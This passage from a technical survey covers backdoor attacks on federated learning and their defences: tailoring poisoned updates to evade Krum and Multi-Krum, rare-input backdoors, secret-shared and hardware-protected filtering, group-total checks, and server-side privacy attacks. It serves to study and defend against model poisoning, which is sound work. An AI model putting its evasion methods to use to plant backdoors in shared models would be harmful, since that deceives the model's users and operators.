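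Losing the rejected updates may barely affect accuracy in a laboratory test, because experimenters usually divide one dataset among all participants, and the remaining ones still hold plenty of examples of each category. In a real system, the rejected updates may come from the only people who use a certain dialect or have a certain illness. Che and colleagues make this objection to systems that reward participants for agreeing with the majority, because participants with rare data score badly even if they are honest.

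When Bagdasaryan and colleagues replaced the average of participants' updates with the median in their word predictor, main-task accuracy fell from 19.3 to 16.2 per cent even without an attack, a loss of about one in six correct predictions. A likely reason is that participants change only the embeddings of words they use. If fewer than half the participants in a round use a word, most of the updates to its embedding are zero, and so is their median. The model then learns nothing about that word in that round, although dozens of people may have used it.

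### Attackers who know the rule

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also found that Krum can favour an attacker. In the example with five numbers, suppose the malicious participant sends 3.5 instead of 40. Its score is then 0.5, the lowest of all, and the server adopts its value unchanged. In a test with 1,000 participants in one round, honest updates were widely scattered. An attacker who controlled only a tiny fraction of the participants had a high chance of being selected by submitting a model close to the current shared model. The attacker also did not need to scale the update, because Krum does not average it with other updates.

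Other detectors have the same weakness, because an attacker who knows what a detector measures can train the backdoored update to look normal on that measure. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported that their attack evaded even detectors that compared the direction of each participant's model with that of the shared model.

*Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) measured how much detection suffers when attackers tailor their updates to the server's rule. The experiments used CIFAR-10 images and 100 participants, with three attackers among the ten participants in every round. The attackers knew that the server used Krum or Multi-Krum, but they could not see honest participants' updates. Tailoring raised the share of malicious updates that Multi-Krum let through from 20.7 to 58.3 per cent. Under Krum, it raised the number of rounds in which the server selected a malicious update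 from 9 to 29.

If the server had picked one of the ten updates at random, it would have chosen a malicious one in about 30 of 100 rounds. Krum did no better than this against these attackers, and in one respect it was worse than plain averaging, because the update it selects becomes the entire result of the round. The final backdoor accuracy was 100 per cent under Krum and 99.7 per cent under Multi-Krum. With a single attacker per round, it was still above 98 per cent under both rules. The fitted attack also reached 97.7 per cent against a trimmed mean, although Subramanian and colleagues had not designed it for that rule.

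### One filter, four sets of conditions

All four of these 2026 studies tested Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, yet backdoor accuracy ranged from 5 to nearly 100 per cent.

| Study | Malicious updates per round | Attack | Backdoor accuracy without Multi-Krum | Backdoor accuracy with Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues | 0.4 of 10 on average | Pixel trigger, ordinary update | 71.5 (clipping and noise) | 9.4 |
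| Zhang and colleagues | 6 of 20 | Pixel trigger, ordinary update | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Che and colleagues | 2 of 10 | Dogs labelled as cats | 47.1 | 42.0 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | 3 of 10 | Pixel trigger, enlarged update | 98.5 | 5.4 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | 3 of 10 | Pixel trigger, update fitted to Krum | 95.6 | 99.7 |

Multi-Krum did best against the enlarged update, which is easy to spot because it lies far from all the others. A norm bound should also stop that attack without anyone inspecting the updates, so this success is weak evidence that inspection helps. Lian and colleagues provide better evidence, since their attackers defeated clipping and noise but not Multi-Krum.

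The attackers in the test by Zhang and colleagues did not tailor their updates to Multi-Krum, so knowledge of the rule cannot explain why it failed. The number of attackers is a more likely reason. Six participants who train on the same trigger send similar updates, so each has five close neighbours that lower its score. In the test by Lian and colleagues, about 95 per cent of rounds contained at most one attacker, and a lone attacker has no accomplices whose similar updates would lower its score.

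The attack in the study by Che and colleagues made the model mislabel ordinary dogs. A server with a few labelled pictures of dogs could notice that, so the attack was not a hidden backdoor. The Multi-Krum filter worked for about 20 rounds and then failed. Che and colleagues argue that all updates shrink as the model settles, so a malicious update of normal size is no further from the honest updates than they are from each other. This explanation would apply to backdoors too. If it is right, filters are weakest late in training, when an inserted backdoor lasts longest.

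Lian and colleagues' results suggest that this is not inevitable. Their attacks began on already-trained models, and Multi-Krum still rejected about 95 per cent of malicious updates on CIFAR-10 and 99 per cent on the simpler images. The CIFAR-10 attackers made six training passes over their data while honest participants made two, which may have made the malicious updates easier to spot. But on the simpler images, both groups made two.

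For late training, Che and colleagues propose to combine part of each update with the participant's training loss, a measure of how badly the current model fits that participant's data. They expect attackers' loss to stay high because their false labels conflict with the main task. In the test with the square trigger, this reduced backdoor accuracy from 23.4 to 9.4 per cent, while a trimmed mean reduced it only to 20.3 per cent. However, each participant reports its own loss, so an attacker who can write any update can also report a false loss, and the server cannot check it without the participant's data.

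### Does variety make inspection useless?

Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that inspection would fail to expose a backdoor even if the server could read every update, because honest updates vary so widely. A filter strict enough to exclude a well-made backdoor would also exclude many honest participants.

Zhang and colleagues measured how differences between participants' data affect one simple check, the average similarity between an update's direction and those of the others. Researchers use a parameter, α, to control how unevenly they divide a dataset among participants. The lower α is, the more each participant's images are concentrated in a few categories. With six attackers among 20 participants and a dataset of 100 categories, the check held backdoor accuracy to 2.2 per cent at α = 1, but accuracy reached 21.0 per cent at α = 0.5. When the attackers divided the trigger among themselves,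 the corresponding figures were 2.6 and 31.6 per cent.

But FedDAB recovered most of this loss by also comparing the signs of each update's largest entries with those of the majority, and by changing the training instructions so that honest updates become more alike. With these additions, backdoor accuracy at α = 0.5 was about 1 per cent. This shows that variety alone does not defeat inspection. The attackers in this test had not fitted their updates to FedDAB's checks, however, so variety might still defeat inspection if attackers did so.

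Tests with pixel patterns also reveal little about rare-input backdoors, where the argument from variety is strongest. An attacker who mislabels European-style sevens sends an update much like that of an honest participant who writes sevens that way, and the server cannot determine which label is correct. In experiments by Wang and colleagues in 2020, attackers who crafted their own updates planted rare-input backdoors despite every filter tested.

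Even an imperfect filter can hinder an attack, but it hinders informed attackers much less. If Multi-Krum lets through 5.2 per cent of malicious updates, as in the CIFAR-10 test by Lian and colleagues, an attacker has to send about 19 updates to get one into the average. At 58.3 per cent, the rate for informed attackers, fewer than two are enough. Fitting the update to the rule adds little computing time. The method of Subramanian and colleagues took 1.29 times as long as the older attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. However, the attacker must know the rule and have data similar to honest participants'. Large differences in the honest participants' data make the attack less reliable, though they can also hinder the server.

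### What the server gains by knowing the sender

A server that reads individual updates can also record who sent them. One suspicious update is weak evidence, but the record would show which participants send them often. This could be especially useful together with a norm bound, which forces an attacker to take part repeatedly and so provides more evidence.

The server needs more evidence to identify an attacker if its filter often flags honest participants too. Suppose the filter flags 42 per cent of an informed attacker's updates, as Multi-Krum did, and 25 per cent of an honest participant's, with each flag independent of the others. After ten updates, the attacker would have about four flags and an honest participant two or three, too small a difference to justify expelling anyone. After 100 updates, the expected numbers are 42 and 25. A server that expelled everyone with more than 33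 flags would then catch about 95 per cent of such attackers and wrongly expel 2 or 3 per cent of honest participants.

Phones seldom send that many updates. Those that trained Google's Japanese keyboard model sent an average of about 2.3 each. They also took part anonymously, so the server would first have to give them lasting identities, which would further reduce privacy. Hospitals that take part in every round, by contrast, would reach 100 updates within a single training run.

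Expelling a participant may not keep the attacker out for long. *Fake or Compromised?* estimates that a fake replacement costs only about $1, although a hospital would be harder to replace. Expulsion also does not remove a backdoor that is already in the model. To remove it, the server would have to repair the model. FedRecover, one of the defences that Lian and colleagues list, does this using stored updates, but keeping them gives an intruder more private data to steal.

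FedDAB normally considers the signs of a participant's last three updates. When Zhang and colleagues removed this history, average backdoor accuracy rose only from 0.83 to 1.13 per cent. The attackers took part in every round and the filter already caught nearly all of them, so the history could add little. It might matter more against attackers who usually pass the filter, but this test does not show that.

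The calculation with flags also assumes that honest participants are flagged at random. A hospital with unusual patients may be flagged in nearly every round because its data differ, and a longer record would only make it look more suspicious. Before expelling the hospital, the server's operator would have to contact it and examine its data and software, which is feasible with 50 hospitals under contract but not with millions of phones.

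## Dividing the inspection among several parties or running it in protected hardware

A zero-knowledge proof can show that one hidden update obeys a fixed rule, such as a norm bound. But Multi-Krum and similar filters compare updates with one another, and no participant can prove anything about updates it has never seen. The filter therefore has to run on all the updates together. To keep any single party from reading an update, designers either split each update among several parties, who compute on the pieces, or run the filter inside protected hardware.

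### Two servers with half an update each

Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, relies on two or more servers whose operators do not pool what they receive. Suppose there are two servers, a participant's update has two entries, 3 and 4, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. The participant draws two random numbers, 57 and 20, and sends them to server A. Server B gets the remainders, 3 − 57 = 47 and 4 − 20 = 85. Each server sees only random numbers. Each then adds up the numbers it receives from all participants, entry by entry, and the servers combine only these totals to get the sum of all updates.

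A norm bound is harder to check, because the servers need 3² + 4² = 25 and cannot get a square by squaring their shares separately. The participant can help by choosing another random number, say 10. It sends the servers shares of 10 (60 and 51) and of its square, 100 (30 and 70). Each server subtracts its share of 10 from its share of 3 and announces the result. A announces −3 and B announces −4, which add up to −7. This reveals nothing about the 3, because the 10 was random. Since 3 = 10 − 7,

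3² = 10² + 2·(−7)·10 + (−7)².

Each server can compute its share of the right-hand side. A gets 30 − 14·60 + 49 = 47 and B gets 70 − 14·51 = 63 (mod 101). These are shares of 9, because 47 + 63 = 110, which is 9 modulo 101. Each server does the same for the second entry and adds its two results. The servers then hold shares of 25, but neither can recover that number from its own share.

Suppose the squared length may not exceed 31. The participant also sends shares of the binary digits of its squared length, 25, which are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1. Using the shares, the servers check that every digit is 0 or 1 and that the digits represent the total they computed. Five binary digits cannot express a number above 31, so the update is within the bound. The servers reveal only results that are zero for every honest participant. In Prio, the participant knows all the values, so it computes the products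 itself, and the servers verify them together in one random test.

But an attacker could exploit the modulus. An update with entries 10 and 1 has a squared length of 101, which is 0 modulo 101, so it would pass as an update of length zero. Systems built on Prio prevent this by having participants share every entry digit by digit, but each digit then takes up as much space as the full entry would. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) puts the extra traffic at more than 1,500 per cent.

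PINE replaces the digits with a random test. The servers multiply each entry by −1, 0 or 1, chosen at random, and add up the results. If the update's norm is small, the positive and negative terms largely cancel and the total stays small. An update large enough to wrap round has a much larger norm, so its total is likely to be large. A single total is weak evidence, so the protocol uses many. For an update of a million entries, the check adds about 40 kilobytes, or 0.49 per cent, to an 8-megabyte message, while the older method adds more than 120 megabytes. For 10,000 entries, the check adds 22 per cent.

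PINE also checks the exact bound. Rothblum and colleagues point out that an earlier protocol with little traffic might accept updates 50 times as long as the bound allows. An attacker could use this slack to scale up a backdoor update by a factor of 50.

### If one server cheats

Two-server systems are already used to compute statistics. *ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives Firefox's usage data and the analysis of COVID-19 exposure notifications as examples. Its protocol adapts the idea to federated learning and assumes that one of the two servers may be malicious.

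In ELSA, the participant supplies the random numbers that the servers use to check its update. It can therefore calculate in advance what the servers should send each other, and it gives them a short fingerprint of those messages. If one server manipulates its messages, the honest server detects that they don't match the fingerprint. This comparison adds 7 to 25 per cent to the running time. The participant could also supply false values, such as 50 for 10², so the servers use up a second set of random numbers to verify the first.

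A cheating server could also exclude all participants but one, and the total would then be that participant's update. The honest server therefore refuses to open a total that contains fewer than an agreed number of updates. With this rule, honest participants' updates stay private even if one server colludes with malicious participants.

One honest server is enough to protect participants' data, but enforcing the norm bound to guard against backdoors takes two. A malicious server can falsify the total or let an oversized update through, so an attacker working with one server can still replace the shared model.

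In tests by Rathee and colleagues, ELSA ran up to 8 times faster than its predecessor Prio and 146 to 305 times faster than another predecessor, RoFL, which relies on zero-knowledge proofs and one server. But ELSA has the same limit as PINE. Because it tests each update separately, it stops model replacement but not rare-input backdoors.

### Filters that run on shares

Two servers can also run Multi-Krum or FLAME on shares, but every multiplication of two hidden numbers requires them to exchange messages. With 32 participants there are 496 pairs of updates, so for a model with 11 million parameters, such as the image classifier ResNet-18, computing the squared distances between all pairs takes more than 5 billion multiplications. When Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) measured FLAME run this way in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, one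 round took about four hours and the servers sent each other 17 terabytes.

The ABBR system, published in December 2025, shortens the updates before comparing them. Both servers multiply their shares by the same table of random numbers, which reduces each update from 11 million entries to 2,332. The table is public, so this step requires no messages. Distances between the shortened updates are close to those between the originals. The servers use these distances only to decide which updates to accept, then average the full-length versions. One round of FLAME with 32 participants took 133 seconds and less than 4 gigabytes of traffic. With 128 participants, it took 16 minutes and 78 gigabytes.

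Shortening the updates hardly weakened the filters. In tests on CIFAR-10 images, two of the ten participants in each round were malicious and sent scaled updates trained to look inconspicuous. Backdoor accuracy was 2.1 per cent when Multi-Krum filtered full updates and 2.2 per cent when it filtered shortened ones. FoolsGold still accepted every malicious update, but backdoor accuracy fell from 92 to 2.7 per cent because ABBR also clips the accepted updates. The tests ran without the cryptography, but this should make little difference because the calculations are the same.

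The same experiments included the rare-input attack of Wang and colleagues, and Multi-Krum held the attack's backdoor accuracy to 3 per cent. In 2020, Wang and colleagues had found that attackers who wrote their own updates got past every filter in the study. It is unclear why Multi-Krum did so much better here, especially since the attackers took part in every round, rather than once in ten rounds as in 2020. The evidence on whether filters stop rare-input backdoors is therefore more mixed than the 2020 results suggest.

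*FLiPD*, a 2026 system by Chandran, Önen and Schneider, keeps the participants' traffic low. One server receives a 128-bit random seed, which it expands into its share, and the other receives the update combined with the same expansion. A participant with 100,000 parameters sends 0.4 megabytes, the same as without protection, compared with 51.6 megabytes under ELSA and 59.1 under Prio. The filtering adds traffic between the servers, which exchange 7 gigabytes per round when there are 100 participants. Chandran and colleagues write that filtering traffic grows with the square of the number of participants, but their total for 50 participants is 3.5 gigabytes, half the total for 100, whereas quadratic growth would give about a quarter.

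The filter in FLiPD counts the bits in which each update differs from all the others, and excludes updates whose count is more than two standard deviations from the mean. This rule can miss a large group of attackers. If a fraction f of participants are attackers who share one count and everyone else shares another, the attackers lie √((1 − f)/f) standard deviations from the mean. This is exactly 2 when f is 20 per cent, so a larger group would never exceed the limit, however unusual its updates were.

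Chandran and colleagues tested the filter with 20 per cent of participants corrupted. When these participants trained on false labels, accuracy on handwritten digits was 68.8 per cent with the filter and 77.2 per cent with plain averaging. They reported only overall accuracy, which is a poor measure of a backdoor that doesn't change the model's output on ordinary inputs.

### Participants as the checkers

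If no second server is available, participants can hold the shares instead. In EIFFeL, a 2022 design, they take the role that the servers have in Prio. Each participant splits its update into shares for the others, who jointly verify that the update obeys a public rule. Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning*, do not count EIFFeL as robust aggregation because the rule applies to one update at a time. Rathee and colleagues write that it does not support participants with little bandwidth.

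BREA (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) compares participants' updates. Participants compute shares of the distance between each pair of updates, and the server reconstructs the distances from these shares and discards outliers, as Krum does. For a model with 1.6 million parameters, each participant must send 1.9 gigabytes per round with 300 participants and 3.8 gigabytes with 600. *RFLPA* (Mai, Yan and Pang, 2024) reduced this to about 82.5 megabytes in both cases.

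RFLPA applies the FLTrust rule, so it compares each update with one reference, which the server computed from 200 clean examples in the experiments. Suppose this reference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Every participant scales its update to the same length, so that nobody gains influence by sending a larger one. The trust score is the similarity in direction,

score = max(0, (g · r)/‖r‖²),

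where g is the scaled update, r is the reference and g · r is the sum of the products of their entries. An update of (4, 3) scores 24/25 = 0.96. An attacker who sends (−30, 40) first has to shrink it to (−3, 4), which scores 7/25 = 0.28. An update of (−4, −3) points the opposite way and scores 0. The new update is the average weighted by these scores, (2.42, 3.23).

The participants calculate the products on shares, using the same polynomial method that secure aggregation uses for its keys. For example, the line 4 + 2x could hide an entry of 4 in the update being checked, and the line 3 + x an entry of 3 in the reference. Three participants acting as checkers hold the values of both lines at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 6, 8 and 10 for the first line and 4, 5 and 6 for the second. Each multiplies its own two numbers, giving 24, 40 and 60. These results lie on a parabola whose value at x = 0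 is 12, the product of the hidden entries. Determining a parabola takes three points, while a line takes only two, so multiplying on shares needs more participants to stay online than adding does.

One round then has four steps.

1. Each participant scales its update and distributes shares of it to the others, encrypted and through the server.
2. Each participant multiplies the shares it holds to get partial results for every update's length and its similarity to the reference, and shares these results out again.
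3. Participants add up what they have received and send the server the final shares. The server recovers one length and one similarity for each update, checks the length and calculates the score.
4. The server announces the scores. Participants weight their shares accordingly and return the totals, from which the server reconstructs only the weighted average.

Much of the saving over BREA comes from hiding ten entries in one polynomial. This alone would give the server several partial similarities for each participant, so a second round of sharing ensures that it receives only a single number. Participants attach commitments (values that fix a number without revealing it) to their shares so that others can detect inconsistent ones, and an error-correcting code repairs a limited number of false calculations. In the tested setting, up to 30 of 100 participants could pool their shares without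 learning anyone else's update.

Mai and colleagues tested two backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 with 30 per cent of participants attacking. They measured how often the model correctly labelled images containing the trigger, so higher is better. Under plain averaging, this accuracy was 28 per cent when the attackers only poisoned their data and 19 per cent when they also scaled their updates. With RFLPA it was 66 and 69 per cent respectively, about the same as the model's accuracy on ordinary images. Without an attack, RFLPA lowered accuracy from 76 to 74 per cent.

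In the tests by Lian and colleagues, however, the FLTrust rule let through most malicious updates on the same images. Running a rule on shares does not make it better at catching malicious updates. The reference may also be unfair to some participants. 200 examples will contain few rare cases, so an honest update that teaches the model such a case may score low.

Computing time limits how many participants a round can include. With 100 participants, each participant needed 3.4 minutes and the server needed 6.7. With 400, each participant needed 43 minutes and the server needed 26. Running comparable filters on encrypted updates is still far slower. Mai and colleagues measured server times of more than a day per round with 100 participants and, in two of three systems, more than six days with 400.

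To avoid burdening every participant, Franzese and colleagues have participants elect a random committee, large enough that most of its members are almost certainly honest. The committee receives shares of all updates and jointly runs a robust aggregation rule. Members learn only the result, and a dishonest minority can't falsify it. Aggregation with one such rule took about 46 seconds of processor time for 1,000 participants and 100,000 parameters. The design has no permanent server, so it could suit competing banks that don't want any one of them in charge.

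### What distances and scores give away

BREA and RFLPA both reveal some information about each update to the server, in the form of distances or similarities. The server cannot reconstruct an update from a distance or a similarity, because each is a single number and an update can have millions of entries. But all the distances together show which participants' updates resemble each other. If two hospitals' updates are close together in every round, that suggests the hospitals treat similar patients.

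A server can learn more by secretly adding a participant that it controls. If that participant sends an update of zeros, its distance from each other participant's update is the length of that update. If it trains on a document that the server suspects someone holds, an unusually close update from another participant would support the suspicion.

In RFLPA the server chooses the reference, so it doesn't need a false participant. It could send a reference with a single nonzero entry, such as the entry for a particular word in a next-word model. The similarity would then show how much of each participant's update falls on that entry. Suliman and Leith found that the sign of such an entry usually shows whether a person typed the word. The server could test one word per round on all participants. Participants would see the strange reference and could refuse it, but they can't check whether a more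 ordinary-looking one comes from clean data.

Keeping the scores hidden also has a drawback. FLiPD's servers never learn which updates the filter excluded, or how many, so they cannot recognise a participant whose updates fail round after round. ABBR hides the distances but shows the servers which updates it accepted and by what factor it shortened each one. The servers can use this information to keep a record of suspicious participants, and it reveals much less than a full table of distances would.

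### Running the filter in protected hardware

A processor with a protected area can run any of these filters on readable updates at nearly normal speed. It hides the updates from the machine's operator by encrypting the area's memory. Intel, AMD, ARM and Nvidia offer versions of this.

Before participants send anything, they must check that the protected hardware is running the right program. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. A participant checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects. If both checks pass, it encrypts its update so that only that program can decrypt it. This procedure, called remote attestation, proves which program is running, but someone still has to read the program to know that it doesn't leak the updates.

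*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) uses such hardware to test models on the participants' own data, because the server, as in most of the designs above, has no realistic data for testing a suspicious model. The server's protected area sends all the local models to protected areas on the participants' machines. There, a program runs each model on the participant's data and records the output of every layer of the network, since a backdoor that leaves the final answers unchanged may still alter the outputs of the inner layers. The program compares these outputs with those of the shared model and of the participant's own model, and repeatedly removes groups of models that differ significantly from the rest. Each participant then submits a vote on every model.

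Attackers can distort their votes by feeding false data to the program, even though the program itself runs as intended. The server therefore sorts the votes into two groups, discards the smaller one and adopts the most frequent set of votes in the larger one. This works only if most participants are honest.

In the reported experiments, CrowdGuard found every malicious model and rejected no honest one, both with 9 attackers among 20 participants and with 49 among 100, except in the first round of training. It accepted all models in that round, but the backdoor did not take hold that early. The results held for pixel patterns, swapped labels and cars in front of striped backgrounds, even when each participant's data came mostly or entirely from one category. In the same set-up, Krum left backdoor accuracy at 100 per cent.

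The attackers knew the method and trained their models to resemble honest ones, including in the outputs of the inner layers. Rieger and colleagues argue that this disguise fails because attackers cannot fit a model to data they have never seen. That is a plausible reason for the method to beat filters that use only the numbers in an update. But they did not test the rare-input backdoors of Wang and colleagues. If no honest participants have a European-style seven, their data will not activate the part of the model that has learned to misread it, and the inner layers' outputs may change much less.

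Checking 20 models took 29.5 seconds in the protected area, compared with 18.1 seconds on the same processor without protection. This is reasonable for a group of hospitals, the main setting the designers had in mind. At the slower speed, a participant in Google's keyboard training would have to download the 6,500 models in one round and then spend more than two and a half hours checking them.

Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected areas through side channels, which are traces that a calculation leaves outside the area, such as its timing or its pattern of memory use. Such attacks can reveal the models or the keys, and an attacker who obtains the key that signs fingerprints can make an ordinary computer pass for a protected one. Rieger and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks from their analysis and refer to existing countermeasures. The risk is greater in CrowdGuard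 than in a system with protected hardware only at the server, because every participant's machine holds everyone's models. A single hospital that breaks the protection on its own machine could read all the others' updates.

Google already trains keyboard models in protected hardware. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, however, the approved program computes the updates itself, so phones send no updates to inspect. A filter in that program would have to look for false text instead.

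### Whom participants have to trust

The designs differ in whom participants must trust to keep their updates private and in what the filter reveals even when everyone follows the protocol.

| Design | Updates stay private only if | Rules it can run | What the server learns besides the combined update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prio, PINE | The servers do not collude | Norm bound and other tests of single updates | Which updates passed |
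| ELSA | The servers do not collude | Norm bound | Which updates passed |
| ABBR | The servers do not collude and follow the protocol | Multi-Krum, FLAME, FoolsGold and similar filters | Which updates it accepted and how much it shortened them |
| FLiPD | The servers do not collude and follow the protocol | A filter based on distances | Nothing about single updates |
| EIFFeL | Too few participants collude to combine their shares | Tests of single updates | Which updates passed |
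| BREA | Too few participants collude to combine their shares | Multi-Krum | All distances between updates |
| RFLPA | At most 30 of 100 participants collude (tested setting) | FLTrust, or Krum at a higher cost | Each update's length and its similarity to the reference |
| Elected committee | Most committee members are honest | Several robust aggregation rules | No permanent server; members learn nothing more |
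| CrowdGuard | Nobody breaks the hardware | Tests of each model on participants' data | Nothing outside the protected area |

Participants cannot verify that two servers are not colluding. The operators could combine their shares without leaving a trace, even years later if both have kept them. A contract between independent organisations and a legal duty to delete the shares both make this less likely. The committee is harder to bribe because its members change and an attacker cannot know in advance who they will be.

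The large number of phones in a round is a further obstacle to any filter that compares all updates. FLiPD's servers exchange 6.8 gigabytes to filter 100 updates of 100,000 entries. With 6,500 phones, they would exchange about 440 gigabytes if traffic grows in proportion to the number of participants, and about 29 terabytes if it grows with the square. A real keyboard model would need more traffic because it is larger. An operator of that size can use PINE, whose overhead for each update does not depend on how many others take part, or filter phones in smaller groups. With fifty hospitals and a model of 100,000 entries, the servers would exchange at most about 3.5 gigabytes per round. Hospitals can also find a second operator more easily, because two of them could run the servers.

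## Checking group totals and the finished model

Filtering hidden updates takes a second server, a committee of participants or protected hardware. With one ordinary server, the operator can still examine the sums that secure aggregation produces and the resulting shared model. It can make the sums more informative by adding up updates from small groups instead of from all participants. It can also ask participants to test the model on their own data.

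### Comparing groups that attackers cannot predict

If the total over 1,000 participants looks wrong, the server can only reject the whole round. SAFELearning, the 2021 design by Zhang and colleagues, instead gives the server an approximate total for each of several random groups. Masks shared within a group cancel in that group's total, while masks shared between groups cancel only in the overall total and hide only the trailing digits of each entry. If three groups' totals for one entry are 3,214, 3,187 and 41,350, the server might see 3,000, 3,000 and 41,000.

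Attackers who knew the groups could place one member in each group and enlarge their updates equally, so that all the group totals looked alike. The protocol prevents this in three steps.

1. The server and every participant each draw a random number and publish a commitment, which fixes the number without revealing it. The server also commits to the number and size of the groups before it learns anyone's number.
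2. Once the numbers are open, a hash of them determines each participant's group. A participant's place depends on everyone's numbers except its own, so it cannot try out numbers until it lands in a chosen group.
3. The server passes on the keys that group members need for their masks, but first changes them in a different way for each pair. Two attackers therefore can't discover that they share a group by noticing that both received the same honest member's key.

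If 27 attackers land at random in 27 groups, the chance that each group gets exactly one is less than one in ten billion.

The server then measures how far each group's rounded result is from the current shared model. If these distances vary much more than in recent rounds, it replaces the farthest group's result with the current model and checks again. Suppose the distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 6, and the limit on their standard deviation is 0.3. The standard deviation is 2.34, so the server replaces the last group's result, and that group's distance becomes 0. The standard deviation falls to 0.07, and the server accepts the other four results.

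Zhang and colleagues tested this with 1,000 simulated participants in 27 groups of about 37, who trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The attackers tried to insert the car backdoors of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, either once at the end of training or in each of the last five rounds. In most scenarios, the server detected every attack, excluded nearly all the attackers and flagged no honest group. The model did not learn the backdoor, and its main-task accuracy did not fall.

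Five attackers (0.5 per cent) who took part from the beginning got a backdoor into the model in the first few rounds, when honest totals still vary a lot, but it faded later. The design failed when attackers outnumbered the groups, which here means more than 2.7 per cent of participants. The server then replaced most groups and training stalled. If attackers are placed at random, 27 of them leave about ten groups without an attacker, 54 leave only three or four, and 100 usually leave none. Anyone who only wants to stop the training can therefore do so with a few per cent of the participants. Even a single attacker makes the round lose about 36 honest updates, because the server has to drop the whole group.

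### Choosing the size of a group

An outlier is much harder to see in a group of 100 than in a group of 5, because each member contributes a hundredth of the average instead of a fifth. The table shows the factor by which the length of a group's total increases when one member is an attacker. The figures are calculated on the assumption that honest updates all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, as they roughly are late in training.

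| Group size | Attacker's update has length 100 | Length 10 | Length 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.7 | 4.6 | 1.12 |
| 37 | 16.5 | 1.9 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 1.01 |

An update enlarged for model replacement stands out in all three groups. The last column uses the norm bound that Lycklama and colleagues recommend, 1.5 times the length of a typical update. An attacker who stays within that bound lengthens the total of a group of 37 by about 2 per cent, far too little to notice.

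Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers must enlarge their updates considerably, even if they spread the attack over several rounds. That is doubtful for backdoors that target rare inputs, since attackers in 2020 tests by Wang and colleagues planted them with updates of permitted size. Comparing group totals therefore mainly stops attacks that a norm bound also stops. Its advantage is that participants don't have to prove anything about their updates.

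Small groups make attackers more visible, but they also hide honest members less. To limit this, SAFELearning rounds the totals of small groups more coarsely. For a group of n members, the rounding step is

2·(1 − √((n − 1)/n))·ε,

where ε is how close a guess must come to a member's update to count as a leak. The step is 0.21ε for a group of 5 and 0.01ε for a group of 100. Zhang and colleagues argue that with this rounding, a group's total reveals no more than the overall total that everyone receives anyway. However, their proof only shows that two upper limits are equal, namely limits on how likely a member's update is to lie far from the average. Equal limits do not guarantee equal leaks. The argument also takes for granted that the overall total reveals little.

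### How much a sum hides

Sometimes a sum reveals part of an individual update. If only one participant in a round of keyboard training typed a rare word, the sum's entries for that word's embedding are exactly that participant's entries. The server still doesn't know who typed the word, but in a group of five there are only five candidates.

Masking protects individual updates, but the server still gets their sum. *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) reports a test in which an attacker saw what one participant sent and guessed which CIFAR-10 images the participant had trained on. When the models were unmasked, 61 to 70 per cent of the images the attacker picked were training images, compared with about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, when they were masked.

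Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, measured what the sum gives away. They treat the other participants' updates as noise that covers the target's update. The server has two candidates, x and x′, knows that the target sent one of them, and must decide which. How easy this is depends on

D = √((x − x′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x′)),

where Σ describes how much each entry of the others' sum varies and which entries vary together. D is therefore the difference between the candidates, measured against the noise that hides it. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the server makes both kinds of error equally often, it is wrong in 50 per cent of cases at D = 0, 16 per cent at D = 2 and 0.6 per cent at D = 5.

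For the two candidates that are easiest to tell apart, Ngo and colleagues estimate that D is at least 2√(d/n), where d is the number of entries in an update and n is the number of other participants. Each entry gives the server only a little information, but the server can combine all of them. With a million entries and 6,499 other participants, D would be about 25, and the server would practically never be wrong. The estimate would fall to 2 only if the round had as many other participants as the update has entries.

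In the experiments, 60 to 90 participants trained very small networks, with 210 parameters for census records and 7,850 for handwritten digits. The server simulated 25,000 updates to estimate how they usually vary. It could keep both error rates as low as 0.5 per cent at once on the census data, and it did even better on the larger network. Raising the number of participants from 60 to 90 helped only slightly.

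These results show that secure aggregation lacks a general privacy guarantee, but they do not show that a server can recover an update from the sum. The server already had two complete candidates, and from thousands of simulated updates, Ngo and colleagues chose the pair that was easiest to distinguish. The two could come from entirely different training data. It would be much harder to tell whether a hospital's data included one particular patient, because one patient's data changes the update far less. The analysis also ignores the rounding in real protocols, which adds a little protection. But the server used only the first round of training, and later rounds would give it more evidence.

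*Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack that infers properties of a single participant's data from sums alone. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) points out that secure aggregation also does not limit what a published result reveals about a blood or tissue donor. The paper tests for such leaks by measuring how well the result fits a person's data, since it tends to fit the donors it came from better than strangers.

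### A server that sends out different models

A dishonest server can target one participant without using statistics. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, point out that updates depend on the model participants receive, which the server chooses. It can send the real model to the target and a manipulated one to everyone else. The manipulated model makes the gradient zero whatever data a participant has, as happens, for example, to the weights that feed a layer in which no neuron ever activates.

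In the earlier example with three participants, the values 4, 6 and 50 added up to 60. If participants 1 and 2 receive the manipulated model, they both send 0, and the sum is 50, which is participant 3's value. The server learns participant 3's update even though the masks work perfectly. The attack succeeds with any number of participants, so larger groups do not prevent it.

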